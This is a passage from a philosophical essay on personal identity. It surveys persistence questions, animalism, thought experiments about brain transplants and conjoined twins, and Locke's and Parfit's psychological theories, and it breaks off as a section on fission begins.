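# Personal Identity and the Boundary of the Self

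## What are we asking when we ask who a person is and where they end?

The philosophy of personal identity deals with questions people face because they are persons: what they are, when they began, and what they could survive. Plato discussed whether anyone continues after death, and the modern debate goes back to a chapter John Locke published in 1694. Besides these questions about time, there is the question of where a person ends in space. A person seems to end somewhere, perhaps at the skin, but transplants and implants make it harder to say exactly where.

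Suppose a woman named Ruth wakes in hospital some weeks after a car crash. Surgeons have given her a donated kidney and a steel hip. She remembers nothing of the past year, and she has become short-tempered. Her sister tells a friend that Ruth is a different person now.

### The questions Ruth's case raises

"Who is Ruth?" could mean several different questions, and answering one leaves most of the others open. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity*, Eric Olson separates these questions and complains that many writers never make clear which one they are discussing.

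One is the persistence question. Is the woman in the hospital bed the woman who was driving the car, and what makes that so? What could have happened in the crash that would have ended her existence? This differs from the question of how the hospital staff know who she is. Her face, her driving licence and what she tells them could all be excellent evidence without being what her continued existence consists in.

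We can also ask how many people are in the bed, although the answer seems obvious in Ruth's case. The simplest rule is one person for each living human organism. Some philosophers dispute this. They argue that cutting the main connections between the two halves of a brain leaves two people in one organism, or that some conjoined twins are two people who share one organism.

We can also ask what Ruth consists of and where she ends. Is she a material thing? If she is, does she extend as far as her skin, and does she include the steel hip? Olson lists organisms, brains, souls and bundles of mental states among the serious proposals about what we are, along with the view that we do not exist, and finds no dominant opinion.

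Ruth's sister had Ruth's temper in mind and was probably not thinking about any of this. Her remark belongs to the characterization question of which traits, values and actions make someone the person they are. An "identity crisis" concerns this question. Two women may both be parents and cyclists, while one defines herself by being a parent and the other by cycling. A man who believes he is Napoleon may even define himself by being an emperor, though he has never been one.

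The question of what matters in survival is more practical. If Ruth faces another painful operation next month, she will dread it in a way she would not dread a stranger's. The obvious explanation is that the patient will be her. But some philosophers hold that the mental link between her and that patient justifies her concern, and that identity itself has no practical importance. Olson tests this disagreement with a case in which surgeons are about to put one man's brain into another man's head. The resulting person will be in terrible pain unless one of the two men pays a large sum beforehand. Olson asks which of them has a reason to pay if both are entirely selfish.

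The word "self" adds to the confusion, and Olson declines to use it. In *Personal Identity and the Self*, Rory Madden (2024) finds that writers use it to mean the thing a person is, some important part or inner core of that thing, or a person's picture of themselves. Someone who says their 1990s self would have hated a song is using the word in yet another way, treating a period of their life as if it were a person. Here "the self" means the person someone refers to as "I", unless an author under discussion means something different.

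### The same person and a different person

"Same" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates them with two white billiard balls. The balls may be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively identical, but they are not numerically identical because there are two of them. If Parfit paints one ball red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is still numerically the same ball. The persistence question is about numerical identity.

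The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* derives the strict rules of numerical identity from two principles. The first is that everything is identical to itself. The second, Leibniz's Law, is that if x is y, then whatever is true of x is true of y. It follows that identity is transitive, meaning that if x is y and y is z, then x is z. This is because it is true of y that x is identical to it, and whatever is true of y is also true of z.

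Leibniz's Law allows a person to change, as long as we date her properties. Without dates, the driver and the patient can seem to be different people, because the driver had her own hip and the patient has a steel one. With dates, the patient had her own hip in March and a steel one in May, and if she is the driver, the same is true of the driver.

Identity must be transitive, but many relations that seem to hold a life together are not. Resemblance fails this test because Ruth looks much the same from one day to the next but nothing like she did at five. Memory fails it too. In Olson's example, which adapts an old objection to Locke, a student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her legal career but has forgotten her youth entirely. If direct memory made someone the same person, the student would be the lawyer and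 the lawyer would be the old woman, but the old woman would not be the student, which transitivity rules out.

Once the two meanings are separated, the sister's remark is no longer puzzling. Parfit points out in *The Unimportance of Identity* that someone who expects to be a different person after getting married does not expect to die. The sister has something to complain about only if the same woman used to be patient and now is not.

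People without philosophical training seem to understand such remarks in the same way. *One—But Not the Same* reports a study in which Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues gave 301 people online a story about a railway worker, Phineas, whose head injury turns him either from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they agreed more with a character who thinks one man has changed or with a character who thinks the original Phineas no longer exists. Their ratings were closer to the second view when Phineas became cruel (an average of 3.32) than when he became kind (2.65). An earlier study with the same story had taken this kind of result to show that moral decline affects judgments of numerical identity. But Schwenkler and colleagues also asked participants to count the people in the story, leaving out the doctors and the two characters who disagree.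 Among the 268 participants whose answers they kept, about 92 per cent counted one person when Phineas became cruel, and 93 per cent did when he became kind.

Their second experiment is closer to Ruth's situation. Surgeons replace damaged brain tissue in an accountant named Jim, and in one version he wakes with no memories. Participants who read that version were less ready to agree that he was "still Jim" than those who read that his mind was unchanged. Yet 90.9 per cent of them counted one person, compared with 86 per cent of those who read about the unchanged Jim, and chance could easily produce that difference.

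The stories do favor that count, since the doctors' patient survives in both. And no survey of how people talk could settle what would really have become of Jim. But the results are strong evidence that "a different person" is normally a comment on character. Some philosophers, however, believe that a drastic enough change to someone's mind would literally end that person's existence. If they are right, the phrase could occasionally be literally true, but the phrase itself doesn't help us decide whether they are.

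### Parts

The hip and the kidney raise a different question, which is what makes one thing part of another. Being inside Ruth does not by itself make the hip part of her, just as a coin does not become part of the child who swallows it. A part also doesn't have to be attached to the rest. *Mereology* (2003), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the formal study of parts and wholes, includes the example of a remote control that is part of a stereo system. Location therefore does not settle what is part of what, so we need a separate account of bodily parthood, the relation a thing has to a body when it is part of that body and not merely inside or attached to it.

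Most theories of parthood share the rule that a part of a part is a part. If the kidney is part of Ruth, then so is every cell in it, including cells that carry the donor's genes. The rule does not cover contents. The child's stomach is part of the child and the coin is in the stomach, but that doesn't settle whether the coin is part of the child. The rule also has some apparent exceptions. A handle is part of a door and the door is part of a house, but it sounds odd to call the handle part of the house. Ruth's fingers are part of Ruth, and Ruth may be part of a hockey team, but the team does not have fingers among its parts. The usual reply is that "part" in these sentences means something narrower, like "working component" or "direct member", and that a narrower relation can break the rule even though plain parthood follows it. Some philosophers conclude from the team example that members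 are not parts of groups at all. Johansson, in *On the Transitivity of the Parthood Relations*, takes seriously the doubts about whether the rule holds for parthood in general, but he accepts it without reservation for spatial parts. Kidneys and hips are spatial parts if they are parts at all.

### What an answer looks like, and what imagined cases can do

Philosophers usually want an answer to the persistence question to complete the formula "a person who exists now is a being who exists at some other time if and only if ...". The condition has to be necessary, so that nobody persists without it, and sufficient, so that anyone who meets it persists. Olson gives matching fingerprints as an example of a condition that is neither. A court may rightly conclude from matching prints that the accused is the burglar. But he could survive losing all his fingers, so matching prints are not necessary,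 and somebody else could have prints just like his, so they are not sufficient. Parfit makes a similar point that people usually keep the same heart and the same character through life but need neither to persist.

The formula's use of "a being" instead of "a person" matters because many philosophers follow Locke in reserving "person" for "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection". Neither an embryo nor a human being in an irreversible vegetative state fits that description. A formula that only told us when one person is the same as another would therefore not cover whether Ruth was once an embryo, or whether she could have survived the crash in a vegetative state, which are among the things people most want to know. Some philosophers, including Trenton Merricks, doubt that the gap in the formula can be filled. They hold that bodily and mental continuity are good evidence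 that someone has persisted, but that no informative set of conditions guarantees it.

A necessary condition has to hold in every possible case, so one counterexample refutes it, even an invented one, as long as it is really possible. Philosophers also invent cases because body and mind nearly always go together in real life, and the theories disagree about what happens when they separate. In Parfit's Teletransporter case, a machine records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and has an exact copy built on Mars. Some people think the traveller arrives, while others think the traveller dies and a replica walks out.

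W. V. O. Quine doubted that either reaction proves much. Quine thought that our words developed to meet past needs, and that we should not expect them to have a hidden logic that covers circumstances nobody has met. Parfit replies that this objection would be fair if such stories left us indifferent, but most of us find we have firm beliefs about whether we would survive. Parfit also makes clear that the stories reveal what we believe, which may be false. *A Response* (Parfit, 1987) adds that impossibility comes in degrees. Copying a brain exactly seems impossible only for technical reasons, whereas floating iron is impossible in a deeper way, and Parfit relies only on cases of the first sort.

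Bernard Williams noticed that the same story about people exchanging bodies supports opposite theories. As Ninan (2021) explains, imagining the procedure happening to oneself favours the view that a person stays with the body, while imagining it happening to other people favours the view that a person goes with the mind. Because the verdict changes with the point of view, it is weak evidence for either theory. Tamar Gendler has a broader complaint about thought experiments on personal identity. Gendler argues that in everyday life we judge that someone is the same person without checking necessary and sufficient conditions, and that this does no harm in actual cases but misleads us in imaginary ones. *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity* replies that Gendler mishandles the main example.

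These worries apply to some invented cases more than others. The case of the student and her library fine is realistic, and the problem it raises for memory accounts of identity is logical, so it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the story. Arguments from cases like the Teletransporter rely on our reactions, and these cases deserve less weight when those reactions change with how the story is told.

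### The main answers

According to psychological answers, someone persists through an overlapping chain of mental connections, such as memories and lasting beliefs. Narrative answers use the story of a life to explain what makes someone the person they are. Physical answers tie a person's continued existence to that of a body or a living organism. *Personal Identity* (Schechtman, 2017), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the older view that a person is an immaterial soul. Psychological answers dominated the debate for most of the late twentieth century. Toward the century's end, the physical answer returned in a biological form, which holds that each of us is a human animal.

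## Is a person a living body?

The woman in the hospital bed has the driver's body, apart from a kidney and a hip. She also has the driver's brain, and she is the same living organism. Each of these facts could support a physical answer to the persistence question. All three answers imply that Ruth survived the crash, but they differ on when she began and what would end her.

*Persons, Animals* describes a bodily view on which people last as long as their bodies do, alive or not. It is hard to say what counts as someone's body, so this view is less simple than it sounds. Ruth's body might include her steel hip, and some philosophers think a person could have a body made entirely of metal and plastic. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) says he has never seen a good account of what makes something a person's body, and he prefers to talk about people and animals.

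The "same brain" answer ties survival to the organ we think with. Most animalists answer "same organism" instead. Animalism is the view that each of us is numerically identical to a human organism. On this view, Ruth is the animal in the bed, not merely something that has an animal body or lives inside one.

Animalists can still allow for people who are not animals, such as gods or intelligent robots, and for human animals that are not people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), most animalists treat "person" as a word like "teenager", which applies to something for only part of its existence. On this view, a human animal usually becomes a person at about age two, when it becomes rational and self-conscious, and it can stop being a person without ceasing to exist.

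Even if we are animals, we need to know what it takes for an animal to persist before we can say what we could survive. Duncan, in *Animalism is Either False or Uninteresting (Perhaps Both)*, complains that the claim that we are animals is compatible with almost every theory of persistence, and quotes two of animalism's leading critics, Mark Johnston and Sydney Shoemaker, agreeing with it. Olson accepts that the claim is only a beginning.

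### How long an organism lasts

Animalists disagree about what it takes for an animal to persist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Olson and Peter van Inwagen hold that an animal persists for as long as its biological life goes on. The materials of a living thing are unstable, so it has to keep taking in new particles, building them into its tissues and expelling what it can no longer use. On their view, the animal ceases to exist when this process ends, so strictly speaking there are no dead animals. David Mackie and Michael Ayers think that an animal lasts as long as its parts keep enough of the organisation that made them fit for life. On their account, a man who dies quietly in bed still exists the next morning as a dead animal, but he would cease to exist if an explosion blew him to pieces.

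The physical answers therefore differ on when a life begins and ends. In an irreversible vegetative state, the patient's body still breathes and digests, but the patient will never be conscious again.

| What has to continue | Were you once an embryo? | Could you exist in an irreversible vegetative state? | Could you exist as a corpse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body | Yes, if the embryo was your body at an early stage | Yes | Yes |
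| The brain | Not before you had a brain | Yes, while the damaged brain lasts | Yes, while the brain lasts |
| The organism's life | Yes | Yes | No |
| The organism's structure | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the structure breaks down |

An early embryo can still split into twins, which complicates the answers about embryos. Olson has argued that a person begins only once twinning is no longer possible. Liao (2009) argues in *Twinning, Inorganic Replacement, and the Organism View* that animalists don't have to accept this.

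Corpses are a problem for animalists who think that an animal stops existing when it dies. If the animal is gone, the corpse seems to be a body that was there all along, in the same place as the animal. Campbell and McMahan (2016), in *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning*, describe two replies from Olson. His earlier reply was that the corpse is a new object that comes into existence when the animal dies. He later leaned towards saying that there are no corpses, only particles arranged in the shape of a body. Mackie and Ayers need neither reply because they think an animal can continue to exist as a corpse.

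Animalism does better with embryos and vegetative patients, at least if ordinary attitudes are a guide. Parents looking at an ultrasound of a twelve-week-old fetus readily believe that they are seeing someone who will later go to school. Families of vegetative patients may conclude that the patient's life has lost its value, but as Olson points out, they don't usually think that a different being has taken the patient's place. Theories that require mental continuity have trouble with both attitudes. *Was I Ever a Fetus?* (Olson, 1997) argues that nobody now alive has any mental continuity with an early fetus, so these theories imply that none of us was ever one.

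### The thinking-animal argument

The best-known argument for animalism doesn't depend on any view about persistence. Paul Snowdon, Ayers and others developed early versions of it, and Olson gives it three premises:

1. There is a human animal in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the one and only thinking being in your chair.

It follows that you are the animal. If you are not an animal, at least one premise must be false.

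Someone could deny that human animals exist. They would not exist if there were no material objects, or if nothing could gain or lose parts, since organisms constantly do both. Few opponents of animalism want to deny that human animals exist, because most of them think that we are made of the same matter as animals or that we are parts of animals, and both views require animals to exist.

The second response is to deny that the animal thinks. But the animal has a healthy human brain, a long education and other thinkers to talk to. If it can't think, presumably no animal can, and dogs are no more conscious than trees. Anyone who denies that the animal thinks has to explain what prevents it from using its brain.

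That leaves the possibility that you and the animal both think, but you are not the animal. There would then be two thinkers wherever we thought there was one. Olson considers the reply that we ordinarily count two such closely related beings as one, so that a woman married to a man and to his animal is not a bigamist. Even if we do count that way, you would have no way of knowing which of the two you are. You may believe that you are the one that isn't an animal, but the animal has the same evidence and mistakenly believes the same thing about itself.

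Critics object that your head also seems to think, and so do larger parts of you, such as all of you except your right leg, so an argument of the same form would show that you are each of those things. This objection is a good reason not to treat the argument as a proof. But it doesn't support the view that we are something other than animals, because every rival view also has to explain why we are not one of these parts.

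### Are there other thinkers in the chair?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shoemaker replies that animals cannot think because they persist in the wrong way. On Shoemaker's theory, a mental state is a state with certain typical causes and effects, and the effects must occur in the same being that has the state. Injury causes pain, for instance, and pain makes whoever is in it recoil. In a story from *Persons, Animals*, a prince named Joe has a disease that is destroying his body. Surgeons move his cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into the healthy body of Chuck, a cobbler in a permanent vegetative state. If Joe had decided before the operation to sell his palace, the person who wakes up in Chuck's body will sell it. By Shoemaker's rule, that person must be the one who made the decision. Thinkers therefore go where their mental states continue to have their effects.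 No animal does that, since the surgeons only move an organ from one animal to another, so no animal is a thinker.

The rule is the argument's weak point. Our decisions do have their effects in us, but perhaps only because nobody's cerebrum is ever moved to another head. An animalist can say that after the operation, Joe's decision has its effects in someone else. Shoemaker's conclusion also applies to every organism, so it implies that dogs don't feel pain. It is easier to believe that they do than that the rule holds in every imaginable case.

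Lynne Rudder Baker replies that a human animal constitutes a person in the way that a piece of marble constitutes a statue. The statue and the marble are in the same place and share all their matter, but the marble existed before the sculptor began. In Baker's view, a person comes into existence when a human animal develops a first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as oneself. Baker writes that we are "fully animals" but "most fundamentally persons".

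To avoid counting two thinkers wherever one person sits, Baker distinguishes between properties a thing has independently and those it has only because of something it constitutes or is constituted by. A marble statue of an ogre is three metres tall only because the marble is, and the marble is ugly only because the statue is. Similarly, you and the animal in your chair are two things with a first-person perspective, but the animal has it only because it constitutes you.

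Baker's account describes the relation between you and the animal without explaining it. You and the animal have the same brain, surroundings and history, so the account still has to explain why only one of you has the first-person perspective in its own right. Baker also holds that a person cannot exist without this perspective, which implies that nobody was ever a fetus. Olson and Witt, in *Against Person Essentialism*, add that such views have trouble explaining the mental powers of fetuses and of people with dementia, who are not self-conscious but may still have some mental life.

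The brain view avoids putting two things in exactly the same place. Campbell and McMahan suggest that each of us is the part of a brain that is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. On their view, the whole animal thinks only in the way a car honks, by having a part that does. Derek Parfit defended a similar view in his 2012 paper "We Are Not Human Beings".

However, a brain can outlast its capacity for consciousness. A dead brain in a jar of formaldehyde is still a brain, but few people would say it is still someone. Campbell and McMahan reply that the conscious brain ceases to exist when it permanently loses that capacity, and that a different object replaces it. Olson (2023) points out in *Partial Twinning and the Boundaries of a Person* that every human being would then have three brains in succession, one before consciousness develops, one during it and one after. On this view,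 the brain in the jar was never in anyone's head. This is strange but, as Campbell and McMahan note, no stranger than what Olson once said about corpses.

Olson has a better objection. Surgeons sometimes remove one cerebral hemisphere to treat a severe illness, and the patient is normally conscious afterwards. A person could lose either hemisphere, so neither is necessary for consciousness. The rest of the brain, without either hemisphere, is not sufficient. So no collection of parts is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and by Campbell and McMahan's definition there are no people. They could say instead that we consist of whatever is directly involved in producing our experience. But the parts of the brain that store memories are probably not quite the same as those that produce experience, so it seems that one thing would be conscious and another would remember.

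Harold Noonan accepts that the animal thinks, but proposes that "I" refers only to people, and that only beings that persist by mental continuity are people. When the animal in your chair thinks "I am a person", its thought is about you, so the thought is true. This explains how you can know which of the two you are, since you are whatever your "I" refers to, but there are still two thinkers in the chair. Olson adds that the animal is as rational and self-conscious as you are. If it isn't a person, there is a rational, self-conscious non-person for every person, and it becomes unclear why being a person should matter.

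### Transplants and remnant persons

The most common objection to animalism uses the case of Joe and Chuck. Most people who hear about it feel that Joe wakes up in Chuck's body. The animal that Joe was supposed to be stays behind with an empty head. Nothing can be separated from itself, so if Joe goes and the animal stays, Joe was never the animal. The same reasoning applies to people who never have the operation, because they too could have been separated from their animals.

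Olson (2016), in *The Remnant-Person Problem*, replies that the objection relies on a general principle that anyone mentally continuous with you must be you. Most of animalism's opponents reject that principle themselves because of fission, an imagined case in which each half of a brain goes into a different head. Both resulting people would be mentally continuous with the donor, but one person cannot be two. Olson also offers a reason why we feel that Joe moves. In real life, someone who remembers your past and has your character is always you, so we come to treat these signs of identity as if they were identity itself. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it, because someone can give up the general principle and still find it obvious that Joe survives when only one person wakes up with his mind.

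Mark Johnston imagines that surgeons have taken out your whole brain and are keeping it alive and conscious in a vat. Someone is then thinking in the vat, whom Johnston calls a remnant person. If you are an animal, you are apparently the brainless body on the table, so the remnant person is someone else. That person can't have existed before the operation, or there would have been two people inside your skin. But it is hard to believe that surgeons could create a person just by cutting away tissue that was keeping a brain alive. Johnston allows that removing a tumour from a fetus might create a person if the tumour had been suppressing the development of a mind, but your body wasn't suppressing one. This argument doesn't depend on who anybody is after the operation. Olson points out that the other half of the operation is just as odd, because the remnant person apparently ceases to exist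 when the brain goes into a new head and regains the kinds of parts it was missing.

Snowdon replies that animalism's opponents also have to accept that surgery can create people. If each half of a brain goes into a new head, there are two people where there was one, and at least one of them is new. Olson notes that Johnston could narrow the principle, since dividing a brain involves more than removing what surrounds it. Snowdon's point therefore refutes the principle as Johnston stated it, but not a slightly weaker version.

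Animalists could avoid the problem by saying that the animal shrinks. On this view, the surgeons cut the organism down to its brain and then give it a new body, so you are the remnant person and go where your brain goes. Pruss, in *Animalism and Brains*, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a man who watches as machines take over the functions of everything below his neck. *Human Persistence* goes further and argues that animalism, properly developed, supports the ordinary verdict even when only the cerebrum is moved. Madden also discusses animalists who question whether psychology is irrelevant to an organism's persistence.

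Whether an animal could survive as just a brain depends partly on biology. Van Inwagen argued that a severed head would be an organism and a headless body would not, because the head needs only a pump while the body needs something like a computer to coordinate its organs. Campbell and McMahan answer with a case reported by the neurologist Alan Shewmon. Doctors declared a four-year-old boy brain dead, but his mother took him home, where he lived on a ventilator with tube feeding and basic nursing. More than fourteen years later, Shewmon examined him and found nothing recognisable left of his brain, including the brainstem. By then the boy had grown, fought off infections and healed from wounds. A severed head, by contrast, could not clean its own blood or make new blood cells. Belshaw also denies, in *Animals, Identity and Persistence*, that a working brainstem is either necessary or sufficient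 for an animal's life.

If the brainless body is still alive, it is very likely the original animal. Olson points out that if it isn't the original, removing a brain would create a new organism on the operating table, and putting the brain back would destroy it. This is Johnston's puzzle with organisms in place of people. Olson's description would also fit a liver transplant, in which nobody thinks the animal leaves with the organ.

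Other animalist answers are stranger. Rory Madden has proposed that the body on the table is still the thinker, and that it thinks with its detached brain across the room. Most of the beliefs in that brain, such as those about where "I" was born and went to school, are true of the animal and false of the brain, so Madden takes them to be the animal's beliefs about itself. Madden concedes that after long enough in the vat, the brain would have so many new beliefs that its beliefs would come to be about the brain, and there would then be a remnant person. Van Inwagen holds that particles make up a larger object only when their activity amounts to a life, which implies that the vat contains no brain, only particles, and no particle thinks. Rooney (2025) looks for an answer in hylomorphism, the Aristotelian idea that an animal consists of matter and a form that organises it.

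Olson admits that he has no satisfying solution, but argues that believers in constitution are no better off. They must say that your brain doesn't constitute a person now, or there would be a small person inside your skull, but that it would constitute one once removed from your head. They would then have to explain why removing the surrounding tissue makes that difference. The brain view solves the problem, since the remnant person is you in new surroundings. Johnston's argument therefore supports the brain view better than it supports Johnston's own view, which is a version of constitution. The argument also assumes that a detached brain could be conscious, which Olson notes philosophers usually take for granted.

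### Twins who share a body

Campbell and McMahan argue against animalism using a real case instead of imaginary surgery. Abigail and Brittany Hensel are conjoined twins with two heads on a single torso, a condition called dicephalus. Each controls and feels only her own side of the body. They have two hearts, two stomachs and three or four lungs (accounts differ), and they share a liver, an intestine and a reproductive system. They have graduated from university and passed a driving test.

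Campbell and McMahan argue that the Hensels are two people who share one organism. Both women have the same relation to that organism, so there is no reason to say that one of them is the organism and the other isn't. They can't both be the organism, because then they would be identical to each other. Campbell and McMahan conclude that neither woman is an organism, and that the rest of us aren't organisms either, since we are the same kind of thing as the Hensels.

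The usual reply is that the Hensel twins are two overlapping organisms. Matthew Liao points to their separate hearts, stomachs, brainstems and spines. Campbell and McMahan respond that the organs work as one system, and that if one heart failed, the other could probably supply the whole body. They also think there could be twins with two heads and almost no duplicate organs below the neck. Olson suspects that the Hensels are two overlapping animals, which would make them no threat to animalism, but he grants that a single animal could have two brains that each support a full mental life.

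Olson says that in such a case there might be only one person, who has two separate mental lives and can be awake in one brain and asleep in the other. This is very hard to believe. Campbell and McMahan observe that cutting off one of the heads would plainly be murder, whereas removing half of an ordinary patient's brain can be good medical treatment.

Olson argues in defence that nobody has a good account of what the two people would be. If the animal constitutes both of them, each is made of all its matter, so each has two heads and presumably both mental lives. If each twin instead consists of the parts she can move and feel, then anyone whose legs became numb and paralysed would lose them as parts, and total paralysis would be instantly fatal. If the twins are parts of brains, the difficulties about hemispheres and memory return. Olson concludes that counting one person may be the least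 bad option. This is a fair challenge to the rival theories, but most people will be surer that there are two people than of any theory about what people are made of.

A rarer condition, cephalopagus, reverses the problem, with one head and two bodies. In a case reported in 2007, the twins had a single cerebrum but two brainstems, two spinal cords and two hearts. If duplicate organs show that the Hensels are two animals, they seem to show the same here. Campbell and McMahan imagine twins like these who grow up with one normal mind. An animalist who counted people by counting thinking animals would have to say that two people were having every thought. Saying that one person can have two mental lives does not help, because here there are more animals than minds. The extra thinker is also a human animal, so animalists would face the same overcrowding they object to in other views. The twins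 in the 2007 report died twenty minutes after delivery, and Campbell and McMahan found no mention of whether they were ever conscious. The objection therefore rests on an imagined case, though one that seems biologically possible.

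## Does a person go where their mind goes?

In one thought experiment, surgeons move Joe's cerebrum into Chuck's head. Most people feel that Joe goes with it, and animalists, who disagree, have to explain why people feel this way. Locke used a seventeenth-century version of the story in *Of Identity and Diversity* to argue that a person goes wherever their consciousness goes.

Locke starts by noting that whether something is the same substance, the same man or the same person are separate questions, which can have different answers. By "man" he means a living human animal, which lasts as long as the same life continues in it, however often its particles change. Whether something is a man doesn't depend on whether it is rational. Locke retells a story about an old parrot in Brazil that answered a prince's questions sensibly, and remarks that people would call such a creature a very intelligent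 parrot, not a man.

Locke defines a person as a being that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". He believes that nobody can see, hear or want anything without being aware of doing so. The same awareness can extend to past actions, and he holds that a person's identity extends back exactly as far as this awareness does.

In the original story, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler just after the cobbler's soul has left, and it brings the prince's consciousness of his past life with it. Locke concludes that the result is the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler. He thinks that each of us probably has a soul, but that for all we know, a consciousness could pass from one soul to another, and the person would go with the consciousness rather than stay with the soul. He also imagines two consciousnesses that take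 turns in one body, one by day and the other by night, and thinks they would be two people, as different as Socrates and Plato.

Locke cared about this partly because it affects who can be blamed. He calls "person" a "forensic term", one we use to assign actions to whoever must answer for them. He thinks punishing someone for what they were never conscious of doing would be like punishing one twin for what the other did. Courts do punish people for things they did while drunk and no longer remember. Locke says this is because a court can prove the act but can't tell whether the person has really forgotten it, whereas God will be able to tell on the day of judgment.

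On this view, if Ruth never recovers her memories of the past year, she should not have to answer for anything she did in it. She should not have to pay a speeding fine from that year, for example, because the woman now in the hospital is the same human animal as the driver but not the same person. Many people will think this excuses her too easily.

### Locke's severed finger

Locke also uses consciousness to decide which matter belongs to a person at a given moment. We feel what touches our hand and care what happens to the hand, so it is part of us. Once someone cuts it off, we no longer feel its warmth or cold, and it is no more a part of us than the most distant piece of matter.

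Locke says that while our consciousness includes our little finger, the finger is as much a part of us as anything is. Suppose that when the finger came off, the consciousness went with it and left the rest of the body. The finger would then be the person, and it would have no more concern for the body it came from. If the body went on living and immediately acquired a consciousness of its own, it would be somebody else, and the finger would not be responsible for what that person did.

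This gives Locke a single answer to two questions, since the same consciousness connects Ruth to her past and marks where she ends. But people don't feel most of what is inside them, and Ruth can't feel her new kidney filtering her blood. Locke can still count the kidney as part of her, because he says that any part of the body "vitally united" to what is conscious in us is part of us. He even allows that matter from one person can later become part of another, as the kidney has. But he describes vital union as the means by which consciousness reaches a part, as if the two always went together. He gives no rule for a numb arm with a healthy blood supply, which has the vital union but not the consciousness.

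### Two objections to memory

Critics have usually taken Locke to mean that a past person is you if you can remember an experience that person had, although it is doubtful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that he held exactly this view. The story of the student and her library fine adapts an objection that Thomas Reid made famous in the eighteenth century. In Reid's version, a general remembers being a young officer but has forgotten a boyhood flogging that the officer remembered.

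The usual fix is to let a chain of overlapping memories connect a person to their past. The general remembers some of the officer's experiences, and the officer remembered some of the boy's, so the general is connected to the boy even though no single memory links them. This solves Reid's problem but doesn't account for dreamless sleep. Nobody remembers anything from those hours, so no chain of memories includes them, and a pure memory theory implies that the person sleeping dreamlessly in your bed last night was someone else.

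Bishop Joseph Butler objected that the theory is circular. The meaning of "remember" seems to imply that people can remember only their own experiences. To know that Ruth really remembers a childhood holiday, and doesn't merely seem to, we would already have to know that she was the child on the holiday. So we can't use memory to explain what makes her that child. The objection affects only the claim that memory is sufficient for persistence, not the claim that it is necessary.

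The standard reply, which Parfit adopts, replaces memory with quasi-memory, which does not require the person remembering to be the person who had the experience. You quasi-remember an experience if you seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and your apparent memory depends on that experience through the right kind of cause. The third condition excludes apparent memories that come from someone else's report. For example, a climber who was knocked out in a fall may seem, years later, to remember hearing himself shout just before it, but only because his companion told him afterwards what he had shouted.

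In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember seeing lightning strike a church tower and a tugboat in Venice. Paul saw this happen, and Jane can work out that the experience was his, just as she could if she seemed to remember shaving and seeing his face in the mirror. The rest of us believe that the experiences we seem to remember were our own. Jane's case suggests that this belief can be separated from the memory. If it can, Butler's objection that memory accounts of personal identity are circular fails.

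Butler may also have meant that when we remember an experience, we are directly aware of a single subject that has lasted since then. Parfit replies with his Teletransporter. Suppose a traveller thinks "snow is falling" just before the machine copies him, and his replica wakes on Mars and thinks "so it must be cold". The replica will be sure, wrongly, that he had both thoughts. If the feeling of being one continuing thinker would be the same whether or not one thinker had both thoughts, it can't be evidence of a continuing thinker beyond the chain of mental states.

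Sydney Shoemaker's revision of the memory theory accounts for sleep. A present state of mind can depend on an earlier one in ways other than memory. You hold most of your beliefs this morning because you already held them while you were asleep, and intentions, desires and character traits persist in the same way. If the theory counts all these causal links, it no longer implies that the person asleep in your bed is someone else.

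### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit turns these repairs into two definitions. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. It comes in degrees, since two days of a life may have thousands of these links between them or only one. Parfit proposes that connectedness is strong if the number of direct links over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

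An example comparing one woman at three ages shows why the theory needs both. The ordinary number of links over a day counts as 100 per cent, so the threshold is 50 per cent. Her percentages are invented, and a real chain would run from day to day instead of in fifteen-year jumps.

| Ages compared | Direct links | Strongly connected? | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 35 | 70% | Yes | Yes |
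| 35 and 50 | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 and 50 | 30% | No | Yes |

Strong connectedness holds across each fifteen-year gap but not across the full thirty years, so it isn't transitive, and identity can't consist in it. Continuity is transitive because chains can be joined. A chain from age 20 to 35 and another from 35 to 50 together make a chain from 20 to 50, however few direct links remain between its ends. Parfit (1973) wrote that identity is "all-or-nothing" in its logic but has degrees in its nature.

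Parfit's full criterion is that a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched. Some defenders of the criterion accept only the normal cause, which involves the same brain. Others accept any reliable cause, and still others accept any cause at all. Only those who accept an abnormal cause can say that the traveller survives the Teletransporter.

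This criterion handles Ruth's case better than Locke's does. She has lost a year of memories, but she still speaks the same language, loves the same people and believes most of what she believed before the crash. Those links easily connect her to the driver. Parfit thinks they might be enough to preserve someone's identity even after complete amnesia.

The figure of one half looks arbitrary, and Marya Schechtman, who defends a narrative account of identity, counts this against the theory. Beck (2013), in *The Misunderstandings of the Self-Understanding View*, replies that this should not embarrass Parfit, because he thinks the question of identity has no real answer in borderline cases. That is a good defence of Parfit, but it doesn't help a psychological theorist who believes there is always a fact about who someone is. Schechtman also objects that insisting on a proper cause brings back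 the sameness of substance that Locke wanted to do without. Beck answers that the causal process is what counts, not the particular piece of matter in which it happens.

### Fission

Any theory of this kind runs into trouble when a mind continues in two places. The trouble builds up in four steps:

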